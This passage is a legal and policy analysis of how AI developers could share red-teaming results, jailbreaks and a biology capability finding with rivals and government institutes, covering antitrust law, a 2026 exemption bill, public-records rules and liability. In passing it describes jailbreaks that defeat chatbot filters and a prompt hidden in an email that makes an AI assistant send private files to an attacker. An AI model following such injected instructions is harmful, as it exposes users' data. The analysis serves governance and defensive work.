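| The bare fact | 12 people: duty officers at CAISI and UK AISI, plus officials and biologists on an agreed list | 24 hours | Encrypted message | 11% |
| The severity | 8 of them, who would advise on the release | 72 hours | Two-page summary | 8% |
| The method | 5 of those 8, who could repeat the test | 168 hours (7 days) | Document that logs each reader | 5% |
| The raw outputs | 2 virologists among the 5 | 240 hours (10 days) | Reading on the company's premises | 2% |

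In the first message, the sender would disclose only that a trial of an unreleased biology-capable model had produced a worrying result and that release was six weeks away. The sender wouldn't name the step, because knowing it could be enough for an attacker to work out where to concentrate. The recipients could still make time and reserve a laboratory.

By the third day, the company would report how much better the volunteers had done, how certain it was of that estimate, and what general kind of task was involved. The estimate might be wrong, so the virologists would revise it after reading the transcripts. They should start reading by the tenth day, which would leave 32 days to test the model again, add safeguards or postpone the release.

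Testers at the two institutes would get the method by the seventh day. They could then run a similar test on a rival's model, if their agreement with the rival allowed it. Other developers would receive nothing at this stage.

If the company instead sent everything to a forum of fifty people, the chance of the raw outputs leaking would rise from 2 per cent to 39 per cent. The bare fact would remain the most likely to leak, but its leak would do the least harm.

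The deadline for reporting results should run from when the company first sees them. If it ran from when the company confirmed them, a company that disliked the results could keep rechecking them and delay its report until release day. The earlier start will produce some false alarms, so the forum should let companies withdraw a warning without embarrassment.

The company and the institutes would also have to choose the two virologists before the trial began. The virologists could read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, but they would need security clearances to compare the transcripts with secret intelligence, and even the lower level of clearance takes 197 days on average.

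## Competition law and cooperation between rivals

Most companies that would join a sharing forum compete with one another. Sharing red-teaming results with a rival may make both companies' models safer, but it also gives the rival information about a competing product. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits the information competitors may exchange and the plans they may make together.

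### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. The section also requires an agreement, so a company that postpones a model over safety concerns does not violate it, even if a rival notices and postpones its own.

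Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If two bakers agree to charge the same for bread, or to bake less of it, a court will not consider evidence that the price was fair. Courts weigh most other agreements for their effects, under what lawyers call the rule of reason:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing improvements.
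2. The defendants show that it also helped competition, perhaps by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

Courts usually weigh exchanges of information this way too, but an exchange can be evidence of a secret agreement that is illegal per se.

Safety does not necessarily count as a benefit at the second step. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, because it feared that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that a profession could not argue that its own field was an exception.

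The government can bring criminal charges for violations, though it generally reserves them for per se offences. Customers or competitors who lost money because of a violation can sue for three times their losses.

### Official guidance

Antitrust worries also slowed the sharing of information about cyber threats. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, acknowledged that some companies hesitated to warn competitors because their lawyers had advised against it. The agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical material, such as malware signatures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement did not cover sharing information about prices, customers or business plans.

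In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that it left AI companies even less certain of what they could do. But the guidelines' main safe harbour (a rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions) was for collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market. The leading AI developers almost certainly have far more than that between them, so the safe harbour would not have protected them.

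The agencies later asked the public what should replace the guidelines. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that asked for guidance on AI security. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust work, invited AI companies to bring specific concerns to the department, which was reportedly considering new guidance, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

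A company that cannot wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In October 2014, for example, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge a platform on which members would share reports of cyberattacks. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

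Such a letter would suit a standing arrangement like the Frontier Model Forum's, because the members could settle the rules once and use them for years. It would be little help with a finding made six weeks before a release, since replies often take months. Private plaintiffs and state governments could also still sue.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages, and courts have to weigh the venture's effects. According to Just Security, this route is generally unavailable because engineers sharing an urgent finding rarely have a formal contract. That reasoning is less convincing for the Frontier Model Forum's members, who signed a contract in 2025, though the Act might not cover everything they share.

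European Union law has a similar structure. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements and looser coordination whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts agreements that bring technical progress or other benefits if consumers get a fair share, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had used technical talks with Daimler to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission accepted that other parts of the talks were lawful, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add exhaust-cleaning fluid. An American exemption would not protect AI companies from a European case like this.

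### Where sharing becomes coordination

Sharing a jailbreak is the easiest of the three test cases. The prompt is technical and contains nothing about prices or plans, and each recipient decides for itself how to block it. The prompt closely resembles the malware signatures in the 2014 statement, so a company that shares it faces very little antitrust risk in the United States.

The capability finding is harder because it concerns an unreleased product. If rivals learn that volunteers did much better at one step of pathogen work, they can test their own models for the same ability. The company should leave out the release date, which rivals don't need for that test and could use to time their own launches. It could also send the finding to a "clean team", a few safety staff at each rival who have no say over products.

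The antitrust risk almost disappears if the company tells only CAISI and UK AISI, because the competitors exchange no information with each other. The government warning carries little antitrust risk for the same reason, as long as each developer decides separately how to respond.

Now suppose the company tells a rival with a similar model that it will wait three months if the rival waits too, and the rival accepts. They have agreed to limit output, as the bakers did. Customers get both models three months late, and neither company risks losing customers to the other in the meantime. Just Security warns that a court might treat coordinated limits on releases as illegal per se, and that public safety is a weak defence even when a court weighs the effects. The offer would be risky even if the rival refused, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude.

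The companies may still have a good reason to want an agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a three-month delay costs a company $2 billion if its rival releases on time and $200 million if both wait. Each might accept the smaller loss for a safer launch but not the larger one. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Either company could wait alone, but in this example that would cost it ten times as much. A government order for both companies to wait would solve the problem without an agreement between them.

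### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the US Senate as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led its introduction in the House as H.R. 9914. The bill would exempt companies from antitrust law for sharing information or assistance relating to certain AI security risks, and for agreeing to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks.

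It covers the potential for any of the following:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
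- AI makes it substantially harder for the people responsible for it to monitor it, contain it or switch it off.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The capability finding clearly falls under the weapons category. The shared jailbreak does too if the answers it produces would be a substantial help, but a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot write insults does not.

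Any two or more "non-Federal entities" could use the exemption. The term comes from the 2015 Act and includes private organisations and state and local governments. Startups, university biologists and evaluators such as SecureBio would therefore have the same protection as the large developers. That would be useful because most of them are outside the Frontier Model Forum.

The bill would require the companies to act in good faith and exclusively for security, and it defines "exclusively" to mean that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves another purpose. A company that receives information would have to use it only for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If it passed the capability finding to the staff who plan its products, it would probably lose its protection.

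The exemption is an *affirmative defence*, so the companies would have to show that they more likely than not met its conditions. A plaintiff would not have to prove that the companies acted in bad faith.

Companies planning a joint delay would also have to notify the head of the Antitrust Division in writing before they began, describing the risk and the scope of the delay. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so they could suspend the release the same day they sent the notice. The notice would stay confidential.

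The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their defence. The Attorney General could also do so by showing that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead. There is no similar ground for stopping a delay that is genuinely meant to improve safety but does great harm to consumers.

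Nobody could use the bill's sharing clause to justify fixing prices, dividing a market, monopolising, boycotting, or exchanging information on prices or costs. These prohibitions apply only to sharing, not to joint delays, although the office of Senator Jim Banks describes them in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) as if they covered the whole bill. A court could still decide that companies that used a delay as a pretext for dividing a market were not acting exclusively for security, but the case would then depend on their motives, which are harder to establish than whether they divided the market.

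The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says companies must notify the Justice Department before "any coordinated action", but the bill itself requires notice only for delays and other limits.

Latta had offered a stricter version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and would have lost the exemption if either agency determined that their conduct was in bad faith or unreasonably anticompetitive. The June version protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. The July bill goes considerably further by also protecting the agreement to delay.

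The table compares how existing American law and the July bill would likely treat each step, from sharing a prompt to agreeing on a delay.

| What a company does | Existing law | The July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sends rivals a jailbreak prompt | Very probably lawful | Protected if the jailbreak creates a covered risk |
| Sends rivals the results of an uplift trial, without the release date | Probably lawful, depending on its effects | Protected if they use the results only for security |
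| Tells rivals its release date | Risky, because they could adjust their own plans | Protected only if the date serves a security purpose |
| Tells rivals its prices | Very risky | Not protected by the sharing clause |
| Offers to wait if a rival waits | Very risky, even if the rival refuses | Probably protected if they give notice before any delay begins |
| Agrees with a rival to wait | Possibly illegal per se | Protected after notice, if they can prove their purpose |

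### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters also tried a faster route through the annual defence policy bill, to which members of Congress often attach measures that might not pass alone. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The headline suggests that the exemption did not survive those negotiations. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

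In early December, it was still unclear whether the final package would include the exemption. By 4 December, party leaders had approved adding three measures on chip exports but had not released the text, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her account of the package's contents does not mention an antitrust exemption.

S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 had gone to the Judiciary committees. If Congress does not act on them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic majorities in both houses. The sponsors are well placed to do so. Lau and colleagues reported that Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, another of the bill's sponsors, are to co-chair a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety.

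### What antitrust law holds back

The best evidence that companies are withholding information comes from cases of copying models by distillation. According to Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, few enough to pass for ordinary use. Several companies could compare account details, network origins and prompt fingerprints to work out which accounts belong together.

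Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified in June that members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed antitrust concerns. Bloomberg's earlier report that three members were sharing information to detect copying is consistent with his account, but harder to reconcile with Just Security's broader claim that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation.

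The difference between identifying and countering makes legal sense, because comparing suspicious accounts is an exchange of technical information. If the companies agreed to cut off the same customers, a court might see a boycott, and a legitimate business blocked by mistake could sue. The sponsors mention distillation more than any other threat, yet their bill might not protect an agreement to cut off customers, because the sharing clause does not permit boycotts. The companies would have to argue that cutting off a customer "limits" the use of AI, and give notice as they would for a delay.

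There is much less evidence for biology. Neither the sponsors nor Just Security describes a case in which lawyers stopped a company from sharing a biological finding.

It is also hard to tell how much of the silence is due to antitrust law. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in off-the-record meetings, but outsiders can't check this. A company that doesn't want to help a rival can use antitrust law as an excuse. Just Security accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also play a part. It lists OpenAI among the companies whose past appeals to government suggested that antitrust law was a barrier, though OpenAI has also said it needs no waiver.

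Fear of a lawsuit can be rational even if a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. If *r* is the chance of losing a case and *D* is the amount the plaintiffs lost, the expected damages are

3 × *r* × *D*.

With a one-in-a-thousand chance and losses of $1 billion, the formula gives $3 million before legal fees. A company gains little by warning its rivals, since most of the benefit goes to them and their users, so $3 million could easily be enough to deter it from doing so. But the worry is weaker for some kinds of sharing, because *D* would be close to zero. Hardly anyone could claim to have lost money from two companies blocking the same jailbreak, for example.

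An exemption might be useful even if companies are exaggerating the legal risk. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued that if companies can coordinate on threats without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". The effect may not be large, though. Companies sharing cyber threats already had an antitrust exemption under the 2015 Act, and many still left Automated Indicator Sharing.

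### Guidance or an exemption

Sceptics of an exemption mostly think existing law can handle legitimate sharing. Kanter argued that antitrust law does not prohibit it. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, wrote that existing laws dealt with dangerous or defective products and contained no exception for AI. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, which is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby. Many wanted guidance, and one asked for "prompt" answers to requests for business-review letters.

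Just Security replies that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, although Mondaq's commentary notes that courts may find the guidance persuasive. The history of cybersecurity information sharing partly supports Just Security's point, since Congress passed a law only 20 months after the 2014 statement. But Just Security concedes that the law may have changed little about what companies were allowed to do, and mainly made it clearer.

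Both sides believe that much technical sharing is already legal, but they disagree about how much reassurance a cautious lawyer needs. The bill would not completely reassure such a lawyer, because an affirmative defence helps only after somebody has sued, and the company would have to show a court that any other purpose was "insubstantial". A safety engineer who mentioned a release date in an email sharing technical information might have to explain why.

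Guidance would probably be enough for the shared jailbreak, and the agencies could publish it without waiting for Congress. It should include worked examples, such as an uplift result sent to a clean team, so that an engineer's lawyer can approve a message the same afternoon. The case for a law is stronger for action against distillation, where the companies want to do more than share information. Guidance would not be enough for joint delays, because it cannot make a per se violation legal.

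### Safety as a cover for collusion

Ferguson objected to the substance of the protection as well as its form. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. Large developers can afford to comply with complicated rules that might ruin a startup, and an exemption would also let them plan together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a ruse". PYMNTS reported in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies.

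This suspicion has precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers over their joint research on exhaust pollution. It alleged that they had used the programme to avoid competing over cleaner equipment, and had agreed that none of them would install a device before the others were ready. The companies settled without admitting the allegations. To outsiders, such a scheme could look much like responsible cooperation on a public hazard.

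Google endorsed the bill, but so did the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, and experts at the conservative Heritage Foundation and American Enterprise Institute. Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division in 2025 and now works on competition policy at American Compass, acknowledged that sharing between rivals can threaten competition but thought the exemption was drafted well enough to minimise the danger. An article in Just Security calls abuse "highly unlikely", though its authors work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the bill.

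Much of this support is for sharing information. Neither the supporters' statements that Banks's office published nor its list of the bill's key provisions mentions agreements to delay a release. Senator Adam Schiff's office explains the provision on these agreements in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

The same confusion appears in the wider debate. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver to work on safety measures with competitors. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Someone could sensibly support the waiver and oppose the broad exemption.

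Just Security makes a serious argument for allowing joint limits. If several American companies have similar new models, holding one back achieves little, because a Chinese developer can distil whichever is available. A company might also want to give the government more than the 30 days of early access in the June order, but be unwilling to if its rivals would still release on time. In both cases, though, the government could set the same period for everyone. Officials would then be responsible for deciding whether the safety benefit was worth the delay, and a startup could at least object to them.

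The bill's safeguards are much better suited to sharing information than to delaying releases. A court can examine who received a jailbreak and what they did with it. It would have much more trouble deciding whether two companies postponed their models because of a biological risk or because neither was ready and both wanted to avoid losing customers. The companies could easily have both motives, and they would hold nearly all the evidence.

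Congress would do better to pass the sharing clause by itself, with clearer protection for joint action against distillation. If it keeps the clause on delays, it should apply the ban on price-fixing and market division to delays as well, and set an end date after which companies must give notice again. A waiting period of even a few days would give the Antitrust Division time to read the notice before the delay began.

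## Public-records law, liability and use by regulators

Even if competition law allowed every kind of sharing, a company would still have to consider what happens to a finding after an official receives it. A lawyer reviewing the capability finding before it goes to CAISI may worry that a journalist will ask the government for a copy, that a regulator will build an enforcement case on it, or that someone harmed by the model years later will use it to prove that the company knew about the risk. Different laws govern each of these uses, so a company can be fairly well protected against a records request and still be quite exposed to enforcement.

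### Requests for government records

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. A report that a company emails to CAISI becomes a government record, but the same report sent only to the Frontier Model Forum does not, because the Act doesn't apply to private bodies.

Companies mostly rely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government. Lower courts used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for data on food-stamp spending at individual shops. It held that information is confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do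 the same. The results of an uplift trial of an unreleased model would probably pass that test. Agencies also generally have to warn a company before releasing such material, which gives the company time to object and go to court.

University groups have less protection. In 1974 a federal appeals court held that a non-commercial scientist's research design was not commercial information because the scientist was not engaged in trade. The same reasoning could apply to a university group that reported a dangerous ability in its free biological model.

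It is also unclear how far the exemption covers results that CAISI's own testers produce, because the agency did not obtain them from the company. Federal laboratories can partly solve this problem by working with a company under a formal cooperative research and development agreement, which allows them to keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years. CAISI is part of NIST, which runs federal laboratories, so a developer could ask for a testing agreement of this kind.

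When the government issues a warning, officials have to protect their own document. Classifying it exempts it from release, but most of the engineers who need it then can't read it. Marking an unclassified document "controlled", as the NNSA did with its list of nuclear warning signs, does not by itself exempt it. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel matters to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. Officials could try the exemption for law-enforcement records whose release might endanger someone's life, but a list of biology tasks written for AI companies is not obviously a law-enforcement record.

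The safest basis for withholding a document is an exemption for material that another federal statute protects. One such statute is the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, under which CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme. If a company voluntarily gives the department information about the security of, say, a power grid, and asks in writing for protection, officials may not release the information in response to a public-records request. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor a private plaintiff may use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent.

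This protection is much stronger than the exemption for business information, but it covers less. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2024), the information must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of the systems that protect it. The definition mentions threats to public health, but only as a possible result of an attack on infrastructure. A company would be unwise to rely on the argument that the capability finding qualifies because a pandemic would overwhelm hospitals, which count as infrastructure. A report sent only to CAISI would not qualify in any case, because CAISI is in the Commerce Department.

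Congress can also make mandatory reports confidential. The federal law on cyber incident reporting, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, exempts these reports from federal, state and local public-records laws.

### Meetings with officials

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency seeks collective advice by setting up or using a group that includes outsiders. The agency must publish a charter, balance the membership, normally give at least 15 days' notice of each meeting, and let the public attend and read the group's papers. It may close a session to discuss classified material or trade secrets, but it must still announce the meeting.

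These rules would not affect a private conversation between CAISI and one developer, and they generally don't cover a group that only exchanges facts. But the recurring meetings in the Johns Hopkins proposal would deal with priorities and testing standards, and participants would soon be making recommendations. Attackers would learn something from a public notice of an urgent meeting on biological models. Under the timetable suggested earlier for the capability finding, virologists would also start reading the transcripts within ten days, which is shorter than the notice period.

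The Secretary of Homeland Security can exempt the department's own advisory committees from these rules. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) had this exemption from its start in 2006, according to CISA's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024). Through CIPAC, the owners of power, water and telephone networks discussed threats with the FBI, CISA and intelligence agencies. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and many owners felt blindsided, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

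The department took almost 16 months to replace CIPAC. In July 2026 it set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which is also exempt. The 2024 notice shows that CIPAC already had the exemption, although CyberScoop described it as a key difference between the two.

The larger differences between ANCHOR-CI and the old structure are in who may join and who decides. ANCHOR-CI has councils for single sectors, industries that span several sectors, regions, and problems that cross sectors. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* lists advanced technology firms and data-centre operators among those that did not fit the old structure, so a council of AI developers looks possible. CISA would have to approve the council, its leaders and its members, whereas industry largely organised the old councils itself. The notice left many rules on membership,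 meetings and records to later by-laws. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the agency to publish its eligibility requirements and explain its decisions, because companies had lost trust in the department.

Some in industry want liability protections as well as closed meetings. WaterISAC complained in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) that ANCHOR-CI lacked the liability protections that had given companies confidence under CIPAC. CyberScoop reported that a representative of public power companies had told Congress those protections were critical to open dialogue. It is unclear what the protections were. CIPAC's exemption from the openness rules is well documented, but such an exemption only allows meetings to be closed to the public. A regulator who attends can still act on what a company says, and the meeting papers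 may still be open to a public-records request.

An AI forum hosted by Homeland Security could use ANCHOR-CI's exemption for discussions of attacks on infrastructure, though a meeting about virology would fit that exemption much less clearly. The Commerce Department has no similar general power to exempt committees, so a forum hosted by CAISI would have to limit itself to exchanging facts or ask Congress for an exemption.

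### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act gives companies far more than privacy. A company that shares a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure under the Act's rules gets these protections, set out in the U.S. Code:

- Federal, state and local agencies must withhold the material from public-records requests.
- Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit over the sharing or receipt of it.
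- No level of government may use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement.
- Exchanging it with a competitor for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law.
- Giving it to the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

The liability shield covers only the act of sharing. If a company warns its rivals about a weakness in its chatbot, nobody can sue it over the warning, but a person harmed by the chatbot can still sue over the weakness. When reporting to the federal government, a company must also generally use Homeland Security's designated channel to be shielded. A company that first reported a weakness by email to CAISI would probably not be protected.

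The limit on regulators has exceptions too. Officials may use indicators to inform rules on cybersecurity. Because the limit protects only "lawful" activity, they may also pursue illegal conduct to the extent that the Act permits. The U.S. Code also allows them to use an indicator to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute related crimes.

The antitrust clause does not permit exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". A release date could easily count as the last of these, so a company should also leave it out of a cyber warning.

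### Whether a biological finding counts

All these protections depend on the definition of an indicator. The U.S. Code defines it as information necessary to describe or identify any item on a list that includes a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the data in it.

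The capability finding almost certainly fails this test. The volunteers had permission to use the model, it worked as designed, and nobody defeated a security control. Any eventual harm would be to people infected by a pathogen, not to computers.

The Act's clause on weapons of mass destruction governs only what officials may do with an indicator they already hold. If an indicator reveals that hackers are helping terrorists build such a weapon, officials may act on it. The clause does not turn a report that a model could help someone build a weapon into an indicator.

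Part of the finding might still qualify. If one volunteer broke into a restricted version of the model, a description of the break-in could be an indicator. The company could then share that description with full protection, but would have no such protection for the part that a virologist needs to read.

The shared jailbreak is a harder case. The prompt defeats the chatbot's filter, which is a technical control. But the Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information, and a filter that blocks virology questions mainly protects the public. The company could argue that a model has lost its integrity once a user can bypass the operator's restrictions. An opponent could reply that the Act excludes actions that solely violate consumer terms of service, which fairly describes many jailbreaks from ordinary accounts.

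If an attacker hides a similar prompt in an email and it makes someone's AI assistant send the attacker private files, that prompt clearly describes a threat to data. A company could therefore have full protection for one jailbreak and doubtful protection for another that uses the same trick, even if the second is more dangerous.

The government warning does not qualify either, because a list of worrying biology tasks does not describe a threat to a computer. The Act states that it creates no duty to act on an indicator, but that provision does not cover a biology warning. If a company receives such a warning, does nothing, and an attack follows, the victims' lawyers will want to use the warning as evidence. A cautious company might therefore prefer an oral briefing or no briefing.

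Section 1706 of the House's defence policy bill would add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure to the Act, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). These definitions might help the Act cover jailbreaks. There is little reason to expect the changes to cover biological capabilities, though, because MeriTalk's summary of them deals entirely with cybersecurity.

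### A law that keeps expiring

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. A spending law revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, as Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026 that applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

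The Senate approved the next extension by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August (MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026)), and the House followed in September, just in time to prevent a lapse. The protections now last until 11 December 2026.

The House defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identified Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, as the main obstacle, because he wants any long renewal to address his free-speech concerns. The defence bill faced other obstacles, including a dispute over military action against Iran. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain in mid-November. Without the defence bill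 or another stopgap, the Act will lapse for the third time.

A clause in the U.S. Code preserves protection for material that a company shared before a lapse. Anything shared during a lapse is protected only if Congress later covers the gap. The first lapse lasted about six weeks, the same amount of time that the company in the capability-finding case has before its release.

In July 2026 several industry associations warned House leaders that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the protections, Federal News Network reported. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the Act's 2025 lapse seemed to have had only a limited effect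 on sharing.

The fact that companies continued sharing suggests that established sharing can survive a short gap in legal protection. This evidence is useful but weak, since companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections or had existing contracts that covered the exchange. It is less useful for predicting whether companies would start sharing a new and more sensitive kind of information without any legal protection.

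### Private lawsuits and legal privilege

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If somebody used the released model to cause an outbreak, the victims' families could ask for the company's test results whether or not it had shared them. They could also demand copies from a forum or an outside evaluator. A judge can limit who sees hazardous material, for instance to the lawyers and their experts.

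Legal privilege is the main exception to discovery. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. A company can usually withhold its lawyer's memo on whether releasing the model would be negligent, but not the scores from the uplift trial.

The company could lose even that protection by sending the memo to officials. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that a company that shows the government a privileged document can't then withhold it from private plaintiffs. The 2015 Act prevents this result for cyber threat indicators, but no equivalent clause covers the capability finding. The company should therefore send CAISI a report written by its scientists that omits the lawyers' opinions.

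Companies sometimes try to make a technical report privileged by having lawyers commission it. Capital One did this after a 2019 data breach that affected about 100 million Americans. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, mainly because it would have needed a similar investigation for business reasons anyway. The bank had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. An AI company tests its models as part of its ordinary business, so it would probably have the same difficulty claiming privilege.

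The fear of lawsuits is easy to exaggerate, because much of the evidence exists before anyone shares it. Let *h* be the chance that the model causes harm that leads to a lawsuit, *f* the chance that the plaintiffs get the finding and win with it, and *D* the damages. The company's expected damages are

*h* × *f* × *D*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *h* is one in a thousand, *f* is 80 per cent and *D* is $2 billion. Expected damages are then $1.6 million. Sharing leaves a clearer record, so suppose it raises *f* to 95 per cent. If the officials' advice also reduces the chance of harm by a fifth, expected damages fall to $1.52 million. With these figures, sharing lowers expected damages if it reduces the chance of harm by more than about 16 per cent.

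A lawyer might still advise silence, because a jury can easily understand a document showing that the company warned the government, while the reduction in risk is hard to prove. If the company shares the finding and then releases the model without changing anything, the record will rightly look terrible.

### The protections applied to the test cases

The table assumes that the 2015 Act is in force and that American law applies.

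| Protection | Shared jailbreak | Capability finding | Government warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records exemption for confidential business information | Probably applies | Probably applies to a company's own results; doubtful for a university group | Does not apply; officials would need classification or another exemption |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Applies only if the weakness affects something like a power grid | Doubtful | Does not apply, since it covers what outsiders submit |
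| Closed meetings under ANCHOR-CI | Possible in an approved council | Possible, but the link to infrastructure is weak | Same difficulty |
| 2015 Act: withholding from public records, limits on regulators, antitrust clause | Uncertain for a biology jailbreak; applies if the prompt threatens a system or its data | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 2015 Act: liability shield | Same uncertainty; a report to the government must normally use the Homeland Security channel | Does not apply | Does not apply |
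| Legal privilege | Rarely covers the prompt | Covers legal advice about the finding, but not the results | Covers a company's legal advice on how to respond, but not the warning |

The capability finding is therefore reasonably safe from a journalist's records request if a company sends it, but it has little protection from regulators. CAISI cannot punish the developer, but no general law prevents it from passing the finding to an agency that can, and the testing agreements that might prevent this are unpublished. If the company had told customers that its model gave no meaningful help with pathogens, a consumer-protection agency could treat the trial as evidence of deception.

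### The case against shields

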